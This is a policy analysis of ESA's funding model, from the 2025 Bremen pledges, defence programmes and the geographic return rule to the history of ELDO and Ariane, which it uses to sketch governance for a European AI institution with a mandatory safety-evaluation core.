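Once a programme is running, each participant has one vote, and members outside the programme cannot vote on matters that concern only that programme. Two-thirds of the participants must approve its annual budget. A new phase needs approval from two-thirds of the participants, who must also provide two-thirds of the money. A country that pays more than a third can therefore block the next phase on its own, although the others may arrange to continue without it.

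The convention makes it hard to leave early. A country may withdraw from a programme over rising costs only if they exceed the programme's financial envelope by more than 20%, not counting inflation. A country that leaves keeps the rights it has acquired, but must still pay its share of the spending already authorised for the current phase. The participants can also agree unanimously at the start that any country that leaves will owe its full original share.

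ESA owns the satellites and equipment on behalf of the participants. A member that helped to fund a programme can ask for the programme's products for its own use, at its own expense. All members, including those that did not fund the programme, may use ESA's inventions and technical data for their own purposes free of charge.

### What ministers paid for in Bremen

ESA's ministerial council met in Bremen on 26 and 27 November 2025 to consider a request for €22.25 billion. Governments pledged €22.07 billion at the meeting, 99% of the request, and ESA later put the final figure at €22.3 billion. In 2022 they had pledged €16.9 billion of the €18.5 billion requested, or 91%, according to The Space Review's *A big win for European space* (2025). Pledges rose 31% between the two meetings, or 17% after inflation.

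The headline figure combines funding for different periods, including €3.79 billion for science over five years. ESA's *Funding boost unlocks future space science programme* (2025) reports that the science budget will grow by 3.5% a year above inflation until 2028, so the members managed to agree unanimously on a real increase.

Mandatory activities make up about 20% of ESA's budget, by The Space Review's estimate. Figures for Germany, the largest contributor, allow a rough check. According to the German Aerospace Center's *Germany invests 5.4 billion euros in the future of European space* (2025), Germany pledged about €1.3 billion for mandatory activities and €3.8 billion for optional ones. It pays 21.39% of the science programme. If it pays the same share of the other mandatory activities, mandatory activities cost about €6.1 billion in all, or 27% of the total. On either estimate, governments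 chose freely how to spend roughly three-quarters of the money.

The national figures below come from Payload's *ESA Secures Record Funding Levels at 2025 Council of Ministers* (2025) and use the total announced at the meeting.

| | 2022 (€ billion) | Share | 2025 (€ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3.48 | 21% | 5.07 | 23% |
| France | 3.14 | 19% | 3.60 | 16% |
| Italy | 3.06 | 18% | 3.46 | 16% |
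| Spain | 0.92 | 5% | 1.85 | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 1.88 | 11% | 1.71 | 8% |
| Poland | 0.19 | 1% | 0.73 | 3% |
| All contributors | 16.9 | 100% | 22.07 | 100% |

Spain doubled its contribution and overtook the United Kingdom, one of only three countries to pay less than in 2022. Poland nearly quadrupled its contribution. National income does not change that fast, so these shifts reflect political choices. Under a fixed scale like CERN's, Poland could not have paid more to gain a larger role, and the United Kingdom could not have cut its payments while the total budget grew.

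There are also large differences between programmes, despite the near-perfect total. The next table is based on ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025), which lists every government's pledges, and on The Space Review for the launcher competition's target.

| Programme | Target (€ million) | Pledged (€ million) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Launcher Challenge (new commercial rockets) | Under 500 | 902 | Over +80% |
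| Earth observation for security and crises, first phase | 100 | 167 | +67% |
| InCubed (commercial Earth observation) | 60 | 93 | +54% |
| FutureEO (Earth science missions) | 1,904 | 1,800 | −5% |
| Human and robotic exploration | 3,773 | 2,976 | −21% |
| Electronic components for spacecraft | 221 | 158 | −29% |
| Preparation of future telecommunications work | 40 | 20 | −49% |
| Adaptations of the Ariane 6 rocket | 304 | 146 | −52% |

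Exploration had the largest shortfall in euros, at almost €800 million, although European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25* (2025) notes that it still received slightly more than in 2022. Governments pledged the money to particular programmes, so ESA cannot simply move the surplus from rockets to exploration. SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Member States Pledge Record Level of Funding* (2025) explains that ESA has to propose adjustments to the participants. One candidate for adjustment was an orbiter that ESA had been developing to bring Martian rock samples to Earth with NASA. ISS Tracker's *ESA weighing options to address exploration funding shortfall* reports that ESA was considering using it for a separate scientific and communications mission.

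The timetable also caused problems. The Netherlands had a caretaker government that could not yet commit to an extra €110 million, and Norway made all its pledges subject to confirmation by the end of the year. An AI institution that raised money only every three years would depend on its members' governments all being able to commit funds at the same time.

### The move into defence

The Bremen meeting was also a test of whether optional funding could contain a disagreement about ESA's purpose. The convention restricts ESA to peaceful purposes, and for decades the agency presented itself as purely civilian. In June 2025 a council resolution allowed ESA to prepare an optional programme for security and resilience, European Resilience from Space (ESA, 2025). The Bremen resolution went further, declaring that ESA's framework "provides the credentials and tools" to develop space systems for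 security and defence, according to slides the agency showed afterwards (ESA, 2025).

The members interpreted the word "peaceful" rather than removing it, which would have required every government to accept an amendment. Renato Krpoun, who chaired the council, said that ESA could take part in defence activities but "nothing aggressive", and that the European Commission or national governments would operate the systems. ESA took the same position in January 2026, when it announced a new directorate for this work that would act "in compliance with" the convention, according to EMSNow's *Europe in Space*. The distinction between developing and operating a system is convenient for ESA but has limits, because a satellite that photographs a border every half hour can help an army choose targets, whoever operates it.

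ESA sought €1.35 billion for the programme. Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new 'non-aggressive' space security initiative* (2025) reported this amount as approved, but the total is hard to check because ESA spread the pledges across its budgets for Earth observation, navigation and communications. The Earth observation part received about €658 million, according to ESA's tables. Spain provided slightly more than half of this, and all but €5 million of Spain's contribution is for a group of satellites that no other member funds. Poland pledged €109 million, or 17%, although it provides only 3% of ESA's total funding. France pledged €10 million, the United Kingdom pledged €0.1 million, and Sweden and Romania pledged nothing.

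Countries that pledged little or nothing may have had reasons other than objecting to the programme. Estonia was missing from the first phase but announced €10 million for later, and a country with good satellites of its own may see little need for shared ones. Militarily neutral members also joined, with Switzerland pledging €20 million, Austria about €14 million and Ireland €1 million. Aschbacher (2025), in *The European Space Context after ESA's 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting*, stressed that governments would keep full control of the satellites they contributed, which probably made the programme easier to accept.

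Optional funding allowed each government to decide how far it would support defence work without stopping the others. But a member that stays out of a defence programme still belongs to an agency with a defence mandate, pays towards the agency's fixed common costs, and has no vote on questions that concern only that programme. The right to opt out is therefore less useful to a government with a moral objection than to one that only wants to save money.

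### The case for and against choosing

The main advantage of optional programmes is that willing members can act without waiting for the rest. Ten of ESA's 23 members raised the €902 million for the European Launcher Challenge. Italy, the third-largest contributor, did not join and spent its money on Ariane 6 and Vega, a rocket that an Italian company builds. If the programme had needed a unanimous vote on funding, as the mandatory science programme does, Italy could have demanded concessions or blocked it.

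Members that lose interest in one programme can also stay in the agency. The United Kingdom cut its total pledge by €172 million but still pays for science and is the lead funder of a satellite to monitor solar storms. Under CERN's rules, a government that wants to pay less than its share has to either persuade the council to agree or leave.

In return, the largest payers have a strong influence on what ESA does. In the launcher competition, France assigned its entire €179 million to the French company MaiaSpace, Spain gave all of its €169 million to the Spanish company PLD Space, and 98% of Germany's €363 million went to two German companies. Germany is also the biggest contributor to exploration. A German will be the first European astronaut to fly around the Moon, which DLR attributes to Germany's long-standing commitment to exploration, and ESA will move about 250 exploration staff from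 the Netherlands to Cologne.

Large contributors can choose to give ESA more control over how their money is spent. Italy assigned all of its €835 million for exploration to particular destinations and lines of work, while Germany left €825 million of its €885 million unassigned. ESA can use unassigned money to fill gaps. An AI institution could require subscribers to leave a minimum share unassigned, but some might then subscribe less.

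The system is worse at funding widely needed work that brings little prestige. Spacecraft of every kind need reliable electronic components, and European governments want to depend less on foreign suppliers, yet the programme for these components fell 29% short of its funding target. The programme that prepares future telecommunications work received only half the funding requested for it. Both programmes cost little compared with rockets, so the shortfalls were evidently not due to a lack of money.

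One country can also badly damage a programme by changing its mind. At Bremen, the United Kingdom moved about €78 million out of TRUTHS, a planned satellite for measuring the climate. Most of it went to FutureEO, where transferred money makes up €83.5 million of Britain's €90 million subscription. Luxembourg similarly moved €24 million from a satellite-servicing and debris-removal mission to optical and quantum communications. The other participants approved such transfers where their consent was needed. The 20% rule therefore protects a programme only as long as the remaining members insist on it, and they may prefer to release a partner that no longer wants to pay.

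### Could Europe repeat its success in space?

Leopold Summerer, who heads ESA's Advanced Concepts and Studies Office, thinks the agency's history is a good precedent for AI. In a Brussels talk reported in Dargan's *Europe's Moonshot Ambitions for AI*, he recalled that the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi had called for a CERN for space, which led first to two organisations and then, in 1975, to ESA. Europe was not among the pioneers of spaceflight, but its countries pooled resources and built a competitive industry. Summerer saw "no good reason" why they could not do something similar for AI if they had very ambitious goals and a framework that combined competition with cooperation.

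The history supports part of this argument. European countries started late in space and now build excellent scientific missions, climate satellites and the Galileo navigation system. ESA's optional programmes also show how governments with different ambitions can keep working together for decades.

But an AI industry would have different customers. Aschbacher writes that public demand drives 70% of the European space economy, so governments can create much of the market by ordering satellites. AI companies sell mainly to businesses and individuals, who can choose an American or Chinese model if it is better. Europe has also not fully caught up in space. By Aschbacher's figures, its share of the world's public spending on space fell from 15% in 2019 to 10% in 2024. He was arguing for more funding, but the decline still weakens the suggestion that cooperation is enough. ESA is better evidence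 that Europe can build an effective joint institution than that such an institution can overtake well-funded competitors within a few years.

### A design with a mandatory safety core

If CERN's 25 member states founded an AI institution on ESA's pattern, all of them would pay for safety research and model evaluation (tests of what a model can do and whether its safeguards work). Each government could also subscribe to a computing facility, a frontier programme, both or neither. The budgets below are illustrative and total about half the yearly cost of Juijn and colleagues' plan.

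| Part | Who pays | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research and evaluation | All 25 members, by national income | €400 million |
| Shared computing facility | 15 subscribers | €1 billion |
| Frontier programme | 5 subscribers | €4 billion |

The core would cost about as much as EMBL or ESO. Under CERN's current contribution scale, Germany would pay €82 million a year for it and Estonia about €0.7 million. A small country could then vote on safety and see the test results without paying for a model it did not want.

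If safety research were an optional programme, governments would have a reason to leave the funding to others. Suppose every euro spent on it brought €3 of benefits, divided equally among 25 countries. A country that paid one euro would get back only 12 cents from it, so it would gain by letting the others pay. If all 25 paid, each would get back €3 for every euro it contributed. A mandatory contribution solves this problem because no member can enjoy the benefits without paying.

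ESA's experience is less discouraging than this calculation. Its Space Safety programme, which monitors dangerous asteroids and solar storms, benefits everyone on Earth. Although the programme is optional, governments funded its €955 million budget in full. However, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom provided 61% of the money, while France, which supplies 16% of ESA's total funding, provided 4%. The programme also builds spacecraft, so companies receive contracts and ministers have projects to announce. AI safety research that finds a flaw in a model may lead only to a report and a delay. Optional funding for AI safety would probably attract a few committed governments, but the budget would depend on them staying committed.

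A mandatory core would have the same weakness as ESA's science budget, because one government could veto any increase. The frontier programme might double in size while the evaluators' budget stayed flat for five years. The members could let a two-thirds majority set the core budget, but some parliaments would object to other countries deciding how much they pay.

A levy on the optional programmes would avoid much of this difficulty. If the computing facility and the frontier programme paid 5% of their budgets to the core, the core would receive another €250 million a year, and this sum would grow with the models and machines that need testing. Only countries that chose to build more would pay more. ESA already charges participants for a programme's share of the agency's common and support costs, so the accounting would be familiar. The core should still employ the evaluators and decide what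 they test. Otherwise the managers of the frontier programme could pressure the people who judge their model.

The arrangement would also help the researchers. Chatham House warned that a separate safety laboratory might struggle to get access to the most capable models. An institution with its own frontier programme could guarantee its evaluators full access to at least one such model, including versions from the middle of training.

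### Who would control the model?

If the five frontier subscribers paid 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% of the cost, ESA's rules for starting a new phase would require at least four of them to agree, and those four or five would have to provide at least two-thirds of the money. The largest payer could therefore block the next training run alone, as could the two smallest together. The 20 other members would have no vote on matters that concerned only this programme.

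This is reasonable for a telecommunications satellite, because members that don't pay for it lose little if it fails. But a powerful AI model could help criminals attack computer systems in all 25 countries, including those that never wanted the institution to build it. Its release would not concern the subscribers "exclusively", to use the convention's word. The drafters of an AI treaty should settle this in advance, so that lawyers aren't left to argue about that word when a model is ready for release.

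ESA's rules on results would also cause problems. If a model's weights count as a "product", each of the five subscribers could ask for a copy. If they count as "technical data" owned by the agency, all 25 members could use them free of charge, which would leave governments with little reason to subscribe. Either reading would create more copies that a thief could steal. ESA's founders had no need to settle the question because satellites are hard to copy. An AI treaty could have the institution keep the weights and guarantee subscribers a certain amount of use through a controlled service.

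Non-paying members should not each have a veto over the model, because few governments would put €1 billion a year into a programme that a country contributing nothing could stop. A better compromise is for all members to adopt safety limits by a two-thirds vote before training starts. The core's evaluators would then apply them, and the subscribers would decide everything else, including the research programme, the budget and the prices. If the model exceeded a limit, training or release would stop until the evaluators were satisfied or two-thirds of all members voted to proceed. ESA's rules for sending technology outside its member states are a partial precedent, because two-thirds of all members must adopt them with the agency's peaceful purposes in mind.

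The frontier programme would still be vulnerable to losing its largest subscriber. Suppose its three-year envelope is €12 billion, and the estimate rises by 25% to €15 billion at the end of the design phase. The country paying 40% would then be allowed to leave. If it did, the combined bill for the other four could rise from €7.2 billion to up to €15 billion, and they would probably have to shrink the model or give it up.

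The participants could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start that anyone who leaves must pay their full original share, as ESA's convention permits. The institution could also order chips in batches, each with its own binding subscription, so that a departure would affect only later purchases. It could also wait to start until governments had pledged most of the money. ESA's tables list thresholds of 60% or 80% for a few programmes, but a frontier programme would need a higher one, because a model trained with 60% of the planned compute might be behind its competitors when it was released.

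No treaty could stop the five subscribers from leaving together and building the model elsewhere, without the other members' safety limits. To keep them, the institution would have to offer something they could not easily get alone, such as the shared computing facility, its legal immunities or a trusted evaluation that made customers more willing to use the model. These benefits would have to be worth more to the subscribers if the limits were stricter.

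## ESA's geographic return rule and how it is calculated

Governments that fund ESA expect contracts in return, and its convention sets out how to calculate that return. Under this rule of geographic return, also known as *juste retour*, ESA compares each member's share of contracts with its share of contributions. If a member falls too far short, the Director General must propose a remedy. The rule is less strict than its reputation suggests because ESA measures the balance across most of its work and over several years, so a country can win little in one programme and make up for it in another.

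### What the convention promises

Article VII of the convention, reproduced in ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution*, sets four aims for the agency's purchasing. ESA must meet the needs of its programmes cost-effectively, make European industry more competitive worldwide, and take advantage of free competitive bidding. It must also ensure that all members take part "in an equitable manner, having regard to their financial contribution".

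Geographic return comes from this duty of equitable participation. Under the article, ESA must prefer companies in its member states as far as possible and give them every opportunity to do work "of technological interest". ESA owes this duty to governments, and the article does not entitle any particular company to a contract.

These aims conflict when the best bid comes from a country that already has more than its share of work. Article VII partly resolves this conflict by letting ESA limit competitive bidding where it would be incompatible with the other aims. ESA can therefore restrict a competition to help a member that has won too little work. But the article makes no such exception to the requirement to buy cost-effectively, and it does not specify how much extra ESA may pay.

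The detailed rules are in *Annex V* of the ESA convention, which covers industrial policy and is available online from Japan's space agency, JAXA. To decide which country a company belongs to, ESA looks at its registered office, where it makes decisions and does research, and where it will carry out the work. The council settles doubtful cases. A foreign company with only a letterbox in a member state would struggle to pass this test. ESA used to treat the currency of payment as evidence of where the work took place, and its officials had to check that the two matched. Now that ESA places contracts in euros, the currency is much weaker evidence, and ESA describes its requirements as even stricter.

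### The return coefficient

Annex V defines the return coefficient as

return coefficient = member's share of contract value ÷ member's share of contributions

A coefficient of 1 means exact balance, which the annex calls the ideal for every country. The contract total covers only contracts that ESA places in its member states, so the calculation excludes what ESA spends on its own staff or on suppliers elsewhere.

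Before adding up the contracts, ESA multiplies the value of each by weighting factors that reflect its technological interest. The council sets the factors, and a large contract can have several. Suppose the council gave satellite instruments a factor of 1 and roadworks a factor of 0.25. A €20 million instrument contract would count as €20 million, and a €20 million road contract as €5 million. Without weighting, ESA could give a country its full return in construction contracts while engineers elsewhere learned to make spacecraft.

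ESA calculates the coefficients every quarter and keeps a running total, which it formally reviews every three years. The original participants in an optional programme can unanimously agree to exclude it from the calculation, and ESA then leaves out both its contracts and the contributions to it. The annex allows similar exclusions for programmes that began under the European Space Research Organisation, one of ESA's predecessors.

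The annex set a minimum coefficient of 0.8 for the first three-year period. The council may change the minimum at each review, but never to below 0.8. According to ESA, the main rule since a ministerial council in March 1997 has been that each country must reach a certain ratio, for example 0.98, by the end of a given period. A country whose exact share would be €90 million could be €18 million short under a minimum of 0.8, but only €1.8 million short under 0.98.

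### A worked example

Suppose a member pays 10% of all contributions, and its companies have won €72 million of €900 million in weighted contracts. Its share of the contracts is 72 ÷ 900, or 8%, so its coefficient is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8, which is exactly the convention's original minimum. Its companies would need €90 million for full balance, €18 million more than they have won.

A new contract worth €18 million would not quite restore the balance, because it would also increase the total that ESA has to divide. The necessary contract, *x*, satisfies

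(72 + *x*) ÷ (900 + *x*) = 0.10

which gives €20 million. If the council had given the work a weighting factor of 0.5, the contract would have to be worth €40 million in cash.

In practice, ESA keeps placing contracts with other countries too. The table shows several cases for the same member, assuming it still pays 10%.

| Case | Member's contracts (€ million, weighted) | All contracts (€ million, weighted) | Coefficient |
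|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 72 | 900 | 0.80 |
| ESA moves €18 million of existing work to the member | 90 | 900 | 1.00 |
| The member wins one new contract of €20 million | 92 | 920 | 1.00 |
| ESA places €300 million more, and the member wins 10% of it | 102 | 1,200 | 0.85 |
| ESA places €300 million more, and the member wins 16% of it | 120 | 1,200 | 1.00 |

If the member wins its normal 10% of the €300 million in new work, its coefficient improves but it remains €18 million short. To catch up, it has to win €48 million.

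Small members' coefficients can change abruptly. A country that pays 1% and has won €7.2 million of the original €900 million also has a coefficient of 0.8. One new €5 million contract would raise it to 1.35. This is a good reason to judge the balance over several years, since a small country may have only a few companies that can bid.

A programme that one country pays for alone can raise its coefficient without reducing its deficit. Suppose total contributions are €1 billion, of which ESA spends €100 million on its own costs and €900 million on the contracts in the example. The member that has paid €100 million now pays another €100 million for its own satellite system, and ESA spends €90 million of this with the country's companies. The member has now paid 18.2% of contributions and won 16.4% of contracts, so its coefficient rises from 0.8 to 0.9, but its deficit is still €18 million.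 A government that wants to know how its companies are doing in shared programmes should therefore look at the deficit in euros as well as the coefficient, and check which programmes ESA has counted.

### From subscription to contract

ESA starts preparing for geographic return while it draws up a programme and its budget. Once governments have subscribed, their shares indicate roughly how much work each country's companies should receive. For contracts above a certain value, the Director General must ask the council to approve a purchasing plan before inviting bids.

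ESA's invitations to tender often contain specific subcontracting requirements, which the prime contractor, the company that signs the main contract and hires the others, must meet when choosing its team. A German prime contractor might look for a Portuguese software company or a Danish maker of power equipment because those countries have paid into the programme and their companies don't yet have enough work from it. The prime contractor still chooses its partners, but it has fewer to choose from.

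The Director General then awards most contracts without consulting the council again. If choosing the company favoured in the evaluation would break the council's instructions, the Director General must explain why an exception is necessary and whether another choice would also be acceptable. The Director General also reports regularly on ESA's awarded and planned contracts. The council can use separate coefficients for categories such as advanced research to see whether a country with a good overall balance is missing out on the most demanding work.

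The annex sets out two steps for correcting a shortfall. If a country is below the minimum at a three-year review, the Director General proposes measures to restore the balance within a year, while following ESA's normal rules for placing contracts. If the imbalance persists after that year, the Director General must propose new measures, and correcting the imbalance then takes precedence over those rules. ESA might, for example, give work to a company in that country without the usual competition.

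This procedure can be slow. If a country falls below the minimum just after one review, almost three years may pass before the next, and then another year before ESA can set its normal rules aside. The Director General can use the quarterly figures to act sooner, for instance by changing the subcontracting requirements in the next invitation to tender. But ESA needs the agreement of a company's government to exclude that company from a field of work on grounds of industrial policy, even if the country has a surplus.

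### What a member can count on

The ESA convention guarantees less than some descriptions of geographic return suggest. Eurospace's *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, a position paper from the European space industry association, describes the system as guaranteeing that a government's investment, minus ESA's management costs, comes back as contracts. The journalist Dubois wrote in *ESA Reviews Controversial Work Share Rule* that a country's industry gets a share of the work "precisely corresponding" to what its government has invested in a programme.

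The convention requires ESA to prefer companies from its member states, count the contracts regularly, and act if a member's overall coefficient is below the minimum at a formal review. The Director General must then propose remedies, but the annex does not oblige the council to adopt them. The annex also provides for no refund if the remedies fail. A member with a coefficient between the minimum and 1 has no right to the correction procedure, although ESA is supposed to aim for 1.

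The convention also does not require balance in every programme. In optional programmes, companies from the participating countries receive particular preference, and ESA may set additional return targets for individual programmes to protect the overall balance. This matters because a country's share of funding can differ greatly between programmes. At a meeting in November 2025, the United Kingdom pledged €53.7 million to NAVISP, a programme for new navigation technology. According to ESA's tables, this was 26% of the programme's funding, while the country provided 8% of all the money pledged at the meeting. If ESA aimed for exact balance within NAVISP, British companies would do about a quarter of the work. Under the overall calculation, they could do less as long as they won more work in other programmes.

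Actual results are close to balance, which explains why people speak of a guarantee. A UK Space Agency evaluation of British spending on ESA puts the country's coefficient at 0.99 at the end of 2024, with a deficit of €41.18 million. If that deficit is the missing 1%, exact balance would have required about €4.1 billion in contracts. Because 0.99 is rounded, the amount could be between €2.7 billion and €8.2 billion, but even the lower figure exceeds the €1.88 billion that Britain pledged in 2022 for three years. The coefficient must therefore cover a longer period. The deficit used to be larger, and the agency attributes the improvement to its efforts to help British organisations win contracts.

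The coefficient compares a member's share of contracts with its share of contributions, so ESA's explanation of the 0.99 as 99 cents in contracts for every euro invested is inexact. In the worked example, ESA spent €900 million of €1 billion on contracts, so a member with a coefficient of exactly 1 would get back only 90 cents per euro. The weighting could change the cash amount further.

European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* gives a return of between 0.9 and 0.95 for all members over five years. These figures seem to be cash returns, since European Spaceflight compares the value of contracts with the money paid in. They cannot be coefficients as Annex V defines them, because those always average 1 when weighted by members' contributions: if one country has less than its share of contracts, another must have more. If the figures are cash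 returns, ESA spends 5% to 10% of contributions on things other than contracts with its members' companies.

### Changes since 2022

ESA's members have supported the principle while looking for easier ways to apply it. In a resolution at their November 2022 ministerial council (ESA, 2022), they praised geographic return as one of the distinctive elements that had contributed to the agency's success. They also called for better use of ESA's "evolving procurement policy" to make the space industry more competitive.

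A year later, the Director General proposed a different way of buying in *Lifting Europe’s Ambitions for a Green and Sustainable Future* (2023), which asked for a service to carry cargo to the International Space Station and back by 2028. ESA would specify little more than what the service should do, and up to three companies would share at most €75 million for the first phase. ESA would allocate this money according to the work that bidders proposed and the funding they could show they needed, whereas it usually starts from what governments have paid. The companies would also have to invest their own money. The document does not mention geographic return, but it promises to comply with ESA's existing rules.

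By June 2024 ESA was planning to test a revised rule called "fair return" on selected pilot projects, according to Space Intel Report. Pressure increased in September, when a report for the EU by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, recommended abolishing geographic return, according to European Spaceflight's *EU Report Advocates for Scrapping ESA Geo-Return Policy*. ESA's members refused to abolish it. In December, Director General Josef Aschbacher told reporters that there was "no question" about whether the rule should apply.

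At the same council meeting, a group of representatives from industry, governments and ESA recommended simplifying the rule. European Spaceflight reported that the group wanted fewer "return lines", the separate accounts in which ESA tracks the balance, and more programmes with broad budgets. Suppose a country pays €10 million into each of two accounts, and its companies win €14 million from one and €6 million from the other. ESA would have to move €4 million of work in each account if it balanced them separately, but none if it combined them. The proposals were due to go to ministers in November 2025.

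The most important experiment, "Fair Contribution", reverses the usual order by adjusting national contributions to match the contracts awarded. European Spaceflight's *Discussions Underway to Relax Geo-Return for European Launcher Challenge* quotes ESA's description, in which companies form whatever teams they need and governments then align their payments with the results of the competition.

Suppose two countries each plan to pay €50 million towards a project. The best team would do €70 million of the work in the first country and €30 million in the second. Under the usual approach, the prime contractor has to move €20 million of work to the second country. Under Fair Contribution, the team stays as it is, and the first government pays €70 million and the second pays €30 million. Both countries have a coefficient of 1 under either approach.

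The new approach lets companies choose better partners, but makes the cost to each government less predictable. If the first government can contribute only €60 million, the project is €10 million short unless the second agrees to pay for work abroad. One fallback is to change the subcontractors. In late 2024, de Selding reported in *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* that prime contractors would be free to build their best teams, on the understanding that ESA could require changes to them later if necessary.

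ESA tried this out in its rocket competition, the European Launcher Challenge. It first preselected companies on criteria that included technical and business maturity, and set a target of €169 million for each. It then held talks with the companies and the countries concerned, according to ESA's *European Launcher Challenge preselected challengers unveiled*. Governments pledged money in Bremen after those talks, and the companies had until April 2026 to submit the proposals on which ESA based its contracts. The competition thus determined which companies could receive money, but governments decided how much to offer each before ESA had finished judging the details.

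ESA's *First contracts kick off European Launcher Challenge* reports a contract of €197.8 million for the German company Isar Aerospace, 17% above the original target. Germany pays most of it, and Austria and Norway contribute the rest. Because governments mostly paid for their own companies, ESA had little need to correct the balance within the programme. If ESA includes these contracts in the overall count, they will tend to move the payers' coefficients closer to 1, much as the nationally funded satellite system does in the example. They will do little for countries that are short of work in other programmes.

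Tying money to particular companies also proved risky. In March 2026, nearly €140 million, or about 15% of the amount pledged, had no recipient, according to isstracker.pl's *Some European Launcher Challenge funding remains in limbo*. Governments had allocated some of it to a company that had since gone out of business, and had never assigned the rest. ESA was trying to redirect the money but warned that the programme could lose it. ESA had to negotiate with each government, and a government whose company has failed has little reason to pay for another country's rocket.

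## What geographic return does to cost, speed and industry

ESA's founders had already seen a cruder way of sharing industrial work fail. In the 1960s the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) tried to build Europa, a rocket to launch satellites, from parts made by different countries. The project failed both because the members divided the work by country and because they put nobody in charge of the whole rocket.

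### A rocket in national pieces

Britain supplied Europa's first stage, Blue Streak, a missile it had cancelled as a weapon in 1960. France built the second stage and West Germany the third. Italy made the test satellites, Belgium the guidance station, and the Netherlands the equipment that received data from the rocket in flight. Australia provided the launch site. According to Krige and Russo's *A History of the European Space Agency* (2000), each government managed its own part of the work, and ELDO's secretariat could do little more than coordinate.

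Edoardo Amaldi, who had called for a CERN for space, warned in 1961 that the partners would struggle to match three stages and a satellite from four countries, and would quarrel if the parts did not fit (quoted in De Maria, 1993, *The history of ELDO*). Amaldi had a stake in the matter, since Italian scientists wanted a national space programme in partnership with NASA. But he was right about the rocket, whose estimated cost had risen from £70 million to £120 million by the end of 1965. In 1966 a British minister complained that the work would take seven and a half years instead of five.

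ELDO never put a satellite into orbit. In June 1970 the British and French stages worked and the German one ignited, as NZPA-Reuter's *Rocket Blast Fails* reported at the time, but the Italian satellite was lost. In November 1971 an improved rocket, Europa II, broke up two and a half minutes after leaving French Guiana.

A commission under General Aubinière, the head of the French space agency CNES, then examined the rocket and its management. It found that no central team was responsible for fitting the parts together, that ELDO's contracts lacked complete specifications, and that companies treated ELDO's staff as bureaucrats. It also criticised the guidance computer, a prototype from a fighter aircraft programme that no other project relied on. Inventing Europe's *Europe goes up with a bang* therefore slightly oversimplifies the verdict when it describes the problem as how the parts fitted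 together, not the parts themselves.

The clearest example of what went wrong was the wiring of the third stage. The wiring in its upper and lower sections broke elementary rules about separating signals from power supplies, and nobody had checked how the two sections worked together. The companies that made them, MBB and ERNO, were both German and worked for the same German consortium, so this fault came from weak central authority rather than from dividing work between countries. The commission thought the rocket could become as reliable as comparable ones if the secretariat gained full technical control and another 21 to 27 million accounting units (worth about a dollar each).

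Dividing the work by nation caused problems earlier, when ELDO's members chose what to build, because they could not change the design without changing who got the work. In 1965 a working group found that the Europa rocket would be better value without its French second stage. A two-stage rocket would have slightly outperformed America's successful Thor Delta and saved about 50 million accounting units, or 11% of the planned cost. The group's French members rejected this option, which would have left French companies without work on the programme. France wanted to skip to a more advanced rocket, but the other members refused, partly because their own teams would have been idle for three to five years.

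The national shares also explain why the secretariat was so weak. ELDO's founders had insisted that their national agencies place the contracts, so they could control what their companies received. A stronger secretariat would have had to take that power from them.

Ariane, the rocket that replaced Europa, still divided the work among countries but had stronger central management. In 1973 France agreed to pay 62.5% of the cost. It wanted CNES to run the project and a French prime contractor to choose foreign partners on price, speed and quality. Other governments still bargained for work, and Britain secured the guidance system for its companies in return for 1.8% of the funding. Later versions of Ariane led the world market for commercial launches. ELDO is therefore strong evidence against letting each government manage its own part of a machine, but much weaker evidence against ESA's rule,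 under which the agency places the contracts itself.

### How the rule could raise prices

The best-known recent criticism comes from Mario Draghi's report for the EU, *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024). Draghi argues that geographic return breaks up supply chains artificially, duplicates factories in small markets and directs ESA's money away from the most competitive companies. He says it also makes it hard for prime contractors to replace a supplier that performs badly, which adds cost and delay.

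Geographic return can raise prices by duplicating factories. Suppose Europe needs ten rocket engines a year, a factory costs €20 million a year to keep open, and each engine costs another €1 million to make. One factory could supply them for €3 million each, but two factories making five each would have to charge €5 million. If Europe needed 100 engines a year, the prices would be €1.2 million and €1.4 million, and the second factory might pay for itself by making the first compete on price. The rule should therefore do most harm where Europe buys in small numbers, as it does with rockets.

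More suppliers also mean more boundaries where companies have to agree on dimensions, software and tests. If every supplier's part connects to every other supplier's, four suppliers have six boundaries and eight have 28. A good prime contractor reduces the number by writing common specifications, but ESA has to pay for that work too. A company that knows only it can fill its country's share has little reason to offer a low price.

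The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, blames the combination of geographic return with cost-plus contracts, under which ESA reimburses a company's costs and adds a profit. The company then has a protected place in the programme and little incentive to save money. ESA can still buy from the cheapest company today and correct the balance elsewhere later, though less often when a country's deficit is large or a formal review is close. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Space industry* says that the rule prevents ESA from choosing the cheapest supplier, which is therefore too strong as a general description.

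Draghi gives no figure for how much the rule adds to prices, and some of the fragmentation has other causes. CEPS's *Building a European competitive edge in space* (2026) attributes slow purchasing to the overlapping responsibilities of the EU, ESA and national agencies. According to *The Draghi Report* (2024), a reply from the European Space Policy Institute (ESPI), European governments and the EU spent €13.9 billion on space in 2022. National contributions to ESA, the money to which geographic return applies, made up €4.6 billion of this, or a third. National bodies kept €6.3 billion, or 46%. Even if ESA abolished the rule, agencies that buy with their own industries in mind would still control nearly half of Europe's public space money.

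European companies also have a much smaller home market than their American competitors. By Draghi's figures, the United States spent $73 billion of public money on space in 2023, compared with about $13 billion in the EU. ESPI criticised Draghi's account of the root causes, partly because it gave too little weight to satellite communications, which sustained Europe's space industry until the late 2010s.

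### Ariane 6

Draghi considers rockets one of the fields that geographic return has harmed most, and Ariane 6 is the obvious test of this claim. Work on the rocket began in 2014. According to IEDOM, the central-bank institute for France's overseas departments, it was meant to cut launch costs by 40%, raise annual launches from between five and seven to 12, and shorten assembly from a month and a half to 12 days.

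Ariane 6 should have entered service in 2020 but first flew in July 2024. By then Europe had retired Ariane 5, lost access to Russia's Soyuz rockets and grounded its smaller Vega C. The EU had to launch Galileo satellites on rockets from the American company SpaceX. Whatever caused the delay, it left Europe without the independent access to space that had been the main reason for funding Ariane.

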